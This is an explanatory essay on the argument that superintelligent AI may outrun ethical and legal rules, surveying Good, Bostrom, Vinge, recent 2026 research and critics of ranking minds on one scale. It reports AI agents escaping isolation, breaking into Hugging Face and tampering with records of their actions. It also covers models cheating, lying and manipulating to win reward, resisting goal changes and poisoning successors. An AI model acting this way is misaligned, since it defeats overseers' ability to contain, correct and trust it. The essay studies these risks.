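# Superintelligence on a rising curve, and whether rules can come in time

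## The argument and the words it uses

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical mind that would far surpass people at nearly all mental tasks. Most writing on the subject now concerns artificial intelligence (AI), and much of it rests on the argument that machine ability is rising and will continue past the human level, and that people could lose control of the machines before any ethical or legal rules exist to prevent it. The British statistician I. J. Good published the core of this argument in the 1960s. In 2026, senior people in the AI industry and members of the US Congress are still making it, with more urgency.

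### The drawing

The argument usually comes with a graph of intelligence over time. Marks on the vertical axis show the level of various creatures, with an ant or a mouse near the bottom, a chimpanzee some way up, and people above that. A line for machines starts close to zero, climbs slowly past the animals, then bends upwards and rises far above the human mark.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known account of the marks in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* Most people, he said, picture a scale with the village idiot at one end and the physicist Ed Witten at the other. He thought a truer scale would start at zero and pass the mouse and the chimpanzee long before it reached the idiot and Witten, who would be close together. AI, he said, would need many years of hard work to reach each animal mark and then "a few moments" to cross the whole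 human range. The blogger Tim Urban drew a staircase instead. *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), a short blog post, reproduces a passage in which he says that a machine two steps above us could not make us understand what it can do even if it tried to explain, and that a machine near the top would be as far above us as we are above ants.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had done something similar in words alone, using cost to measure distance. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much, but from there only a "small percentage increase in cost" would buy "the baby Newton and better".

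Good and Bostrom both place the whole range of human ability in a thin strip of the scale. The argument depends heavily on this, because if the strip is thin, a line that took decades to reach the bottom of it may pass the top very soon afterwards, even without accelerating. The drawing isn't evidence that the strip is thin, since whoever draws it chooses where the marks go. Bostrom has separate grounds for his choice, mainly the small biological differences between ape and human brains.

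A rising curve of intelligence also needs a scale of intelligence for its vertical axis. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) identify the underlying assumption that all intelligent beings have a place, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. They reject this assumption as arbitrary. Although it concerns how minds rank, claims about the speed of progress depend on it. Without such an ordering, Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, whatever is growing exponentially cannot be intelligence.

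### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. All minds, whether animal, human or artificial, fall at least roughly on one line from less to more intelligent.
2. People do not stand near the top of that line.
3. AI will reach the human level and go well past it.
4. The passage from the human level to far beyond it will be short compared with the time people need to make rules.
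5. Rules that come after the passage cannot restore human control.

The conclusion is that people could permanently lose control of AI unless rules are in place before it becomes superintelligent. This is only a possibility, since an ungoverned superintelligence might still turn out harmless, through luck or its makers' good work. The usual advice is to start on the rules now.

A critic can accept that minds form a ranking and still think there is little room above us. Good allowed for such a ceiling in 1962, though he thought it "odds on" that none exists. Anyone who believes in a ceiling close to the human level must also deny that AI will go well past people. But a critic can deny this without believing in such a ceiling, because there may be plenty of room that machines never reach. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993)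 sketched how that might happen. If engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, its performance would level off, and the world would have very powerful computers but no runaway.

Denying the ranking itself undermines more of the argument. "Near the top" and "past" mean nothing without an order, so the premises about room above us and about AI passing us both fail as worded. The worry may still survive in a narrower form, because a machine that beat people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers might get out of control wherever it ranked overall, or even if no overall ranking existed.

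In the premise that the passage will be short, "short" means shorter than the time governments need to make rules. The premise could therefore be false, because AI may improve slowly or governments may act quickly. The research organisation Forethought argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that an intelligence explosion would force decisions much faster than human institutions normally make them, and that by default there would be no time for long deliberation or trial and error. But the passage does not have to be sudden for the premise to hold. If a law takes ten years, a passage of five years is short enough. Legislators could be ready even for a very fast passage if they acted on a forecast before it began, which is why people who accept the argument press for an early start.

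The remaining premise is that late rules cannot restore control. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival and be able to block any interference with its aims. In his later talk he considered the reply that people could switch the machine off, and asked why chimpanzees had never flicked the off switch on humanity. He answered that people anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do so better. One can accept all of this and still reject the premise for machines with suitable goals, though it is strongest for a machine whose goals somebody got wrong. Bostrom himself saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity, and such a machine would presumably accept correction.

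### What the terms mean

In this debate, intelligence means the ability to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel adopt this definition and cite related ones by several computer scientists. It makes intelligence a matter of degree, since even a simple device can achieve some goals in some environments and no finite thing could achieve every goal everywhere. The goals need not be worth having. Bostrom gives the example of an AI with the goal of making people smile. While it is weak, it does useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it may find that putting electrodes in people's facial muscles works better. Under this definition, greater intelligence does not by itself lead to better conduct, so good conduct needs some other source.

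Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, is limited to particular tasks. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, outplayed people at chess but could apply its skill to nothing else. Definitions of human-level AI vary. The AI company Google DeepMind, in a statement that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, describes it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Bostrom and his colleagues surveyed AI experts about AI that could do almost any job at least as well as an adult human. A system could meet DeepMind's definition and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs, so a forecast of human-level AI means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

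The usual definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In 2003 he had used a similar definition to exclude both Deep Blue, which was clever in only one domain, and the scientific community, which does things no individual can do but is too loosely connected to count as one intellect. He observed that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Vinge also distinguished a mind that merely runs faster than a human one from a mind that is better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would arrive at any human insight.

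Since 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Late that year, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported a warning about superintelligence from Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta. It explained that Wang was using the term for a self-improving system far beyond the best human minds in virtually every domain, not as President Trump's alternative word for AI. The argument uses the word in Wang's sense.

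Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in ability that this process might cause. *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (Kottke, 2015) quotes Urban's description of a system that starts at the level of the village idiot and works on its own intelligence until it reaches Einstein's level, at which point the next improvement is easier to make and larger. If each round of improvement were instead harder than the one before, machines might keep improving themselves for decades without an explosion.

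A fast take-off is a move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in months or less. Bostrom's guess in 2003 was more extreme, "perhaps a matter of days rather than years". Good's word "explosive" was much milder. In a note to his 1962 essay, he defined it as progress far faster than any before in science, which could describe a development spread over several years.

"Ethical rules" can mean two things that are easily confused. They can be laws and norms that bind developers, such as limits on what a company may build or release, or values and constraints that developers build into the machine. Good's 1962 essay touches on both. He hoped for machines that were properly "motivated", and eventually for a single machine under the control of the United Nations. Vinge trusted neither kind of rule. He argued that the economic and military advantage is so great that a legal ban would only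 ensure that somebody else got the machines first. He also thought that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals.

Laws and built-in values can also be late for different reasons. Legislatures have to pass laws, whereas researchers have to find a way to give a machine goals that still hold in situations nobody foresaw. A parliament can't create such a method by voting for it, but it can require companies to use a safeguard once somebody has invented one. Being late may also do more harm in the case of values. A late law might still stop the next machine, but Bostrom argued that an agent with a clear highest goal will generally refuse to exchange it for another, because the exchange would make the present goal less likely to be achieved. If he is right, the makers of a superintelligence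 have to choose its goals well the first time.

### Height and steepness

How capable AI eventually becomes is a separate question from how quickly it improves. The online *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow take-off in which AI reaches the average human level, but some people remain smarter than the machines for another fifty years. That gives people time to work with the machines as equals, test and retest their programming, and build institutions. The AIs of 2190 may still be superintelligent, but the premise that AI passes quickly through the human range is false in this scenario.

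Rapid progress can also stop early. Under the ceiling that Good imagined in 1962, machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the music and poetry would be uninspired compared with the work of gifted people. Such machines could arrive within a year and change many trades without ever becoming more intelligent than their owners. So rapid progress does not show where progress will stop. Even with proof that physics sets no limit near the human level, we would not know when a machine will reach that level.

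The steepness of the curve is also hard to establish, because a ranking gives only an order. If a machine moves up one rank every year, numbering the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 produces a straight line, while numbering them 2, 4, 8, 16 produces an exponential curve. The ranking gives no reason to prefer either numbering, so the bend may come as much from the choice of units as from the machines. Whatever the curve's shape, the argument about rules needs only a comparison between the months or years from human-level AI to superintelligence and the months or years that rules take. Anyone who can recognise the two levels can measure the time between them.

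### Where the argument came from

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959, but later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that is far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us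 how to keep it under control".

Quotations of Good often leave out that condition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel end their quotation just before it, while Vinge keeps it. Good did not dwell on it either, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His dates were badly off. In 1962 he guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that it would exist before the end of the century. These errors are evidence against his forecasting, but not against his argument that such a machine could design better machines, because that argument includes no dates.

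Vinge turned Good's intelligence explosion into an argument about control. He complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge expected a runaway "beyond any hope of control" and called it the Singularity. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

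Bostrom's 2003 paper shifted attention to the goals that designers give the machine at the start. At the end of the paper, he judged that the overall risk would be lowest if people built a superintelligence with great care and "as soon as possible", because it could help against other dangers, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war. By the 2015 talk, a year after his book, his emphasis had shifted to solving the control problem in advance, or as much of it as anyone can solve before knowing how the machine will work.

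Wang made the same kind of argument in a statement in late 2026. According to Common Dreams, he warned that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities, and that people might lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He did not explain how to measure a factor of 1,000.

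## The case that machines will far surpass us before rules are ready

People who accept the argument spend most of their effort defending two of its premises, that AI will go well past the human level and that it will do so before anyone has made adequate rules. They base the first mainly on biology and computer hardware, and the second on how fast AI might do research. Several senior people at AI companies publicly argued for the second premise on those grounds in the autumn of 2026.

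### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, describes two drawings of the scale of intelligence in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. The first runs from the village idiot at the left to Einstein at the right. Yudkowsky calls this parochial because it covers only the minds we deal with socially. The second puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the idiot and Einstein almost touching and a long empty stretch to their right. Bostrom's scale has the same layout, with Witten in Einstein's place.

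Yudkowsky measures the distance between minds by how much their brain designs differ. The idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he supposes that only minor genetic differences separate them. A chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom Yudkowsky had admired since childhood, saw the second drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to reading habits, because he had learned from science fiction at twelve to expect a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet, at the far end of the line. He concedes that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

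They may have been measuring different things. Einstein and the idiot are close neighbours in anatomy but very far apart in their contributions to physics, where the idiot is level with the chimpanzee. A forecaster needs a third measure, the extra work required to take a machine from the idiot's ability to Einstein's. Anatomy offers only a hint about this. If small biological changes were enough to produce Einstein, small engineering changes might be enough too, but engineers don't build AI the way evolution built brains. The line also treats intelligence as one quantity, an assumption that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have since discussed directly.

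A better argument that intelligence can exceed the human level is that evolution never designed the brain for science. Yudkowsky points out that multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he and Soares work, adds that a bigger brain needs a wider birth canal, which past a certain width makes it harder to walk upright. Engineers can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. It would be a strange coincidence if the limit that the human pelvis sets on intelligence were also the limit set by physics. This is good evidence against a ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't show how high the real ceiling is.

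MIRI's evidence that machines pass quickly through the human range comes mostly from games. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game, studied no human games, and was better than any person after three days. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play itself repeatedly and find out who won each game. Diplomats and biologists don't get such quick and certain feedback, so we may not learn much about diplomacy or biology from these cases.

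The argument also works for machines less capable than a Jupiter Brain. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do whatever a person can do through a computer. Such a model would be just to the right of Einstein on Yudkowsky's line, but it could still far surpass people if it ran very fast or in very large numbers.

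### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading group notes, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom describes in his book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals can't. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the other two, so in the long run all three could accomplish the same things.

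In the notes' example of looking up a fact on the internet, someone who works ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. There is no obvious way to multiply quality by ten. Wang's "1,000 times smarter" is therefore unclear if it refers to quality rather than speed or number of copies.

One reader of the notes doubted that adding more researchers helps much. He argued that the world has far more trained composers than eighteenth-century Vienna had, but not many Mozarts. By his informal count, the number of significant discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. On either explanation, a million artificial researchers would achieve much less than a million times what one achieves.

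Bostrom compares the physical parts of brains and computers. Electronic components can work ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. A computer can also have many more components than fit inside a skull, and probably a better memory. MIRI also gives a figure of ten million for switching speed, but grants that chips currently use far more energy than brains for the work they do.

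We can't infer from these ratios how fast a machine would think, because that also depends on how many small steps a thought takes. A pocket calculator, for example, doesn't think, even though its transistors are much faster than neurons. A more useful observation from MIRI is that current systems already write prose and computer code orders of magnitude faster than any person.

Copying could matter more than speed. A human researcher needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education, and nobody can copy the result. Once a company has trained a capable model, it can run as many copies as its computers will hold. Bostrom adds that engineers could edit such minds without destroying them, and that some kinds of AI could share memories directly. He also notes that copies could have the same goals and so cooperate more easily than people do.

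Suppose a machine thinks 50 times faster than a person and a legislature needs two years to pass a law. The machine would have a hundred years of thinking time between the first draft and the final vote, as though the legislators had started the bill in 1926 and finished it in 2026 without learning anything new in between. It would have about eleven and a half years during a twelve-week public consultation, and almost seventeen days while officials slept for eight hours.

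The hundred years apply only to thinking. Chemical reactions, shipments of parts and clinical trials would take as long for the machine as they do for us. Bostrom notes that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. It might do a century's work in mathematics while the law was being passed, but much less in medicine. It would also have to be intelligent enough to use the extra time. In Vinge's example, a dog whose mind is sped up never arrives at a human insight.

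Quality is the hardest of Bostrom's three forms to picture, so writers compare it to the gap between chimpanzees and people. A moderate difference in brains has given people cities and spacecraft, and what happens to chimpanzees now depends largely on human decisions that they can't understand. If a machine stood in the same relation to us, our future would depend on its decisions. The comparison shows that a fairly small difference between minds can lead to a huge difference in power. But we have an advantage that chimpanzees never had, because AI companies build the machines and can try to choose their goals and test them before release.

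### A century in ten years

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, writing for Forethought in March 2025, think very capable AI will arrive and change the world too quickly to leave time for rules. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

To show what that would be like, they compress the inventions and crises of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations in the real crisis, later wrote that if the administration had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

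MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that human thought and political timetables would not speed up along with technology. If everything ran ten times faster, including people, the same history would just take less time. They suggest imagining that the past century had brought the same inventions while everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, by the time a law that took two years to pass came into force, twenty years' worth of new technology would have arrived since its first draft.

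They expect the speed-up because AI labour is growing so fast. By their estimate, AI models become about ten times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5 times. Together, these give a 25-fold yearly increase in the number of AI workers the world could run. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. While AI does only a small share of the world's research, its growth hardly affects the total. Once it does about as much as people do, total research effort starts growing at close to the AI rate.

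The estimate relies on trends as of early 2025, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect power supplies and other limits to slow some of them within a decade. They also expect the amount of discovery gained from extra research effort to vary by field. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, because researchers there can work by reasoning or simulation, while particle physics and drug development depend on slow or expensive experiments.

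MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some hard decisions can wait until a well-behaved superintelligence can help, but not decisions about problems that arrive before it does. Someone might, for instance, design a new biological weapon without a superintelligence. Some solutions are also available only for a limited time. Their example is an agreement to share power after human-level AI arrives, which is feasible only beforehand. The likely reason is that countries and companies will agree to share while any of them might lose the race, whereas a winner has little reason to. Reforming slow institutions can't wait either, since they would also be slow to reform themselves.

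### A warning from the people who build it

On 28 September 2026, more than twenty researchers published a paper about what could happen if AI took over AI research. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that the researchers wrote in a personal capacity and that the paper came from a University of Cambridge programme. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, also published it.

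*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers an explosion in which automated research and development (R&D) would compress years of AI progress into months or less. The paper focuses on software because a company can use an improved model to help build the next one almost at once, whereas new chips need factories that take years to build. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one company's computers could do the work of at least several million of the best human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. With research fully automated, even the present rate of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much.

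The paper lists obstacles that could slow or stop the process, including a shortage of computing power, discoveries that become harder to make, tasks that machines can't yet do and training runs that take months. According to the paper, the early evidence, though mixed, suggests AI could overcome these obstacles. The Axios article *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) stresses the paper's view that an explosion is far from certain. The paper also allows that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give governments more time.

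Their explanation of why rules would come late is more specific than Forethought's. AI can speed up digital defences as well as digital threats. In cybersecurity, for example, it could help defenders as quickly as it helps attackers. Other defences need factories and trucks. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Law is also a slow defence. A model could draft a bill in minutes, but legislators would still have to debate it and vote.

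Governments may also not know when to start writing rules, because companies use their newest systems internally before anyone outside sees them. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. If they are right, a legislature that waits for public evidence of an intelligence explosion could start after it has begun.

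### The lectures and the post of November 2026

Paul Christiano sees the danger as much nearer. He co-invented a standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, led safety work at the US government's AI agency until 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto, speaking only for himself. His central claim, in the transcript from Christiano and Wiblin, is that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one individual trying to stop the US military.

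Christiano said that no model exists for calculating the probability of an AI takeover, and that any figure is a subjective opinion. If companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could, he thought a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real risk was much lower because companies would not go that fast, but he still called it exceptionally high, even with realistic government action. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. His tone had become more urgent since then, but the coin flip assumes the fastest possible development, so it doesn't show that his estimate had tripled in two months.

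One reason he gave for the change was a test built from jobs of about ten hours that companies give to freelancers. AI systems had done fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier, and now they managed around 40%. He also thought that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than the whole previous decade had. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his argument that machine learning research is a lot like mathematics, so the same thing could happen there and set off recursive self-improvement. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts more money and attention. His estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration had risen from 50% to about two thirds in two months, based on data he had little confidence in. He mentioned that three researchers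 from METR, which measures AI abilities, had reached a similar conclusion after weeks with Anthropic's private data but couldn't publish the results.

Christiano said that if progress continued as it had since 2018, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think much faster. In Bostrom's terms, they would be superintelligent in speed, numbers and quality at once. Extrapolating a trend this far is risky, and Christiano agreed that the present pace can't last for ever. But he saw no evidence that it would slow within those four years.

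Wang published his warning on 22 November, less than two weeks after the second lecture. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) sets out Wang's reasoning. In December 2024, an OpenAI model solved the hardest problems in a well-known American school mathematics competition. Wang argued that those problems demanded more raw ability than most engineers or business people need at work. Models still couldn't do those jobs because they lacked specialist knowledge, context and practical skill. Over the next two years these gaps narrowed, and models became good at programming, hacking and working by themselves.

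A claim by a mathematician at Anthropic prompted the post. He said he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. Wang concluded that a lack of intelligence no longer holds models back. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", and that progress in nearly every field could become too fast for people to understand or monitor.

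Mathematicians were still checking the proof when Wang wrote. If it fails, he loses his most striking example, though not his point about ordinary jobs. A bigger weakness is that fast thinking speeds up experiments less than any other part of research. If experiments are what remains, AI could be far better than any scientist at having ideas and still have to wait months for results. That would leave more time for rules in medicine and engineering, but much less in software, where an experiment is just another program to run and where recursive self-improvement would take place.

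### Why both kinds of ethical rule would have to come first

People, unlike chimpanzees, build the machines that could surpass them and can choose those machines' goals. This helps only if they choose well and can correct their mistakes. Christiano's first lecture was mostly about why they might fail. He argued that because companies train models by rewarding high scores, they get models that pursue high scores and will increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When trainers penalise the cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more skilfully instead of stopping. He thought none of the available remedies was reliable yet.

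His main example was an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Christiano thought an attempted takeover would unfold in nearly the same way, though he acknowledged that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely. The incident is good evidence that containment can fail, though it only weakly supports the claim that today's systems seek power.

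Bostrom's worry about values built into the machine is that a superintelligence would resist having its goals replaced. Chan and colleagues add that, once AI does most of the research, a system with bad goals could "poison" the development of its successors. Its makers might then switch it off and still find the same fault in the next model. At present, companies retrain their models all the time, and the models don't prevent it. So there is much better evidence that training can instil the wrong goals than that a machine would manage to keep them. People who share this worry answer that if a superintelligence did resist correction, we would not get a second chance to correct it.

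Laws would have to come early because they act on people. A court can order a company to shut a system down, but the order achieves nothing if the company can no longer obey it. Even while people remain in control, the most useful measures cannot be improvised. Chan and colleagues say that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so governments should prepare them in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

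The two kinds of rule, values built into machines and laws that bind companies, also depend on each other. Researchers need time to learn how to give a machine good values, and a law could provide it by slowing companies down. Inspectors would also need legal power to check whether a company has succeeded, or each company would judge its own work. But laws alone might only delay a machine that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

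### Prohibition, a slower pace and preparation

People who accept this case disagree about what to do, mostly because they disagree about whether anyone can build a superintelligence safely. Yudkowsky and Soares want to prohibit it. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build one with anything like today's understanding and methods. On this view, rules for building it carefully are useless because no safe method exists. The campaigner Andrea Miotti also calls for a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), and wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

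In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Common Dreams, it would outlaw the development and use of superintelligent systems, pause work on advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. People who share Vinge's objection to bans now usually warn that China would build superintelligence first. Supporters of a ban reply that China has the same reason to be afraid. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated an international deal.

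Others would allow the technology but slow it down. Clark's newsletter describes the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, signed by about 1,337 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Clark reports that the signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of several leading companies. Amodei, who had published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, also signed. Asking for the means to slow development is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown, but it is still notable from people who are paid to speed development up.

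In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger thezvi (2026) summarises Christiano's advice as soon pausing improvements to the most advanced AI methods until security and alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) have caught up. If a company developed a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, Christiano thinks there is a good chance that the system would leak or that somebody would steal it, and the thief might not hold it back. He therefore wants companies to improve their security before they have anything that dangerous to protect.

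Wang's position is less clear. He wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI and that the industry would probably have to leave its "default path", but he didn't propose an alternative. Fithian complained that Wang never suggested in the post that his own company should slow down or that the government should force it to. In a follow-up, Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all AI companies to use most of their computing power for serving customers instead of for recursive self-improvement. Zuckerberg's proposal would also slow the pace, but voluntarily.

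A slower transition can still be very fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote a well-known AI forecast, published a plan in 2026 to spread the transition over a longer period. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) says that even under this plan, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, and change would feel faster than in any earlier period. Legislators would have more time than in an intelligence explosion, but far less than they are used to.

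Preparation requires the least agreement, because it is useful whether or not anyone manages to slow AI down. MacAskill and Moorhouse would spread data centres and chip supply across several democracies so that no single group controls them, and remove the red tape that stops officials from using advanced AI. They also want lawyers to start now on questions such as the rights of digital beings. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI is doing, and governments to write emergency plans. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside the companies. Some of their proposals go further than preparation, such as the speed limit on the growth of AI abilities included in GovAI's summary of the paper.

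The researchers Field interviewed were divided about regulatory "red lines", limits that companies must not cross, but almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent. Transparency is easier to support because it doesn't commit anyone to stopping. It would give governments earlier warning of an intelligence explosion, but the warning would help only if they had already decided how to respond and had the legal power to do so.

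## The case against ranking minds on one scale

A government that wants early warning of an intelligence explosion needs a measure of intelligence to watch. Critics of the idea that all minds fall at least roughly on one scale, from less to more intelligent, doubt that such a measure exists. They agree that machines already do some things much better than people, but they don't think these abilities add up to a position on that scale. Some conclude that the fear of superintelligence rests on a confusion.

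### Squirrels, calculators and ladders

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), a *Wired* essay, Kevin Kelly states the objection bluntly. He complains that graphs like Bostrom's treat intelligence like loudness, which makes it easy to imagine someone turning it up until it far exceeds ours. He thinks intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, each with its own range. If so, he argues, the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

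Most of Kelly's evidence comes from animals. A squirrel can remember for years exactly where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. If intelligence were one quantity, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla. Kelly says scientists have many measures for different types of animal thinking, but no single one that would produce such a ranking. Similarly, a pocket calculator is better than us at arithmetic and a search engine has a far better memory, yet nobody calls either superhuman.

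He also compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution, with fish at the bottom and people at the top. Biologists can draw the family tree of life as a disk, with the earliest organisms at the centre and all living species around the rim, since cockroaches have been evolving for as long as we have. This comparison is weaker than the squirrel example. We can still rank species with equally long histories by running speed, so the disk alone doesn't rule out ranking them by intelligence.

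Kelly's other main argument is that engineering trade-offs prevent any machine from being the best at everything, so a general-purpose mind will do each job less well than a specialist. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can beat any person at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects the same of AI. He predicts something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago, rather than a nuclear explosion of intelligence. Many new kinds of mind would appear, different from ours but not superior to it.

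The comparison with industrial machines fits software badly. Nobody can cheaply turn a crane into a sewing machine, but a general AI system that needs to play chess can run a chess program. Kelly is right that a designer with a fixed budget has to choose what to improve, but AI companies can also increase the budget.

### An order that nobody defended

The philosopher Vincent Müller wrote in the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects the Singularity by 2045, seem to assume that intelligence is one-dimensional and that all intelligent agents can be ranked in a single order. In his view, neither man discusses intelligence at length in his books.

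In a total order, we can compare any two members, and the comparisons are consistent. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cleo, then Ann is taller than Cleo. In a partial order, we can compare only some pairs. A small suitcase fits inside a large one, for example, but if one is long and thin and another is short and fat, neither fits inside the other. Comparing Kelly's animals may be more like comparing suitcases than comparing people's heights.

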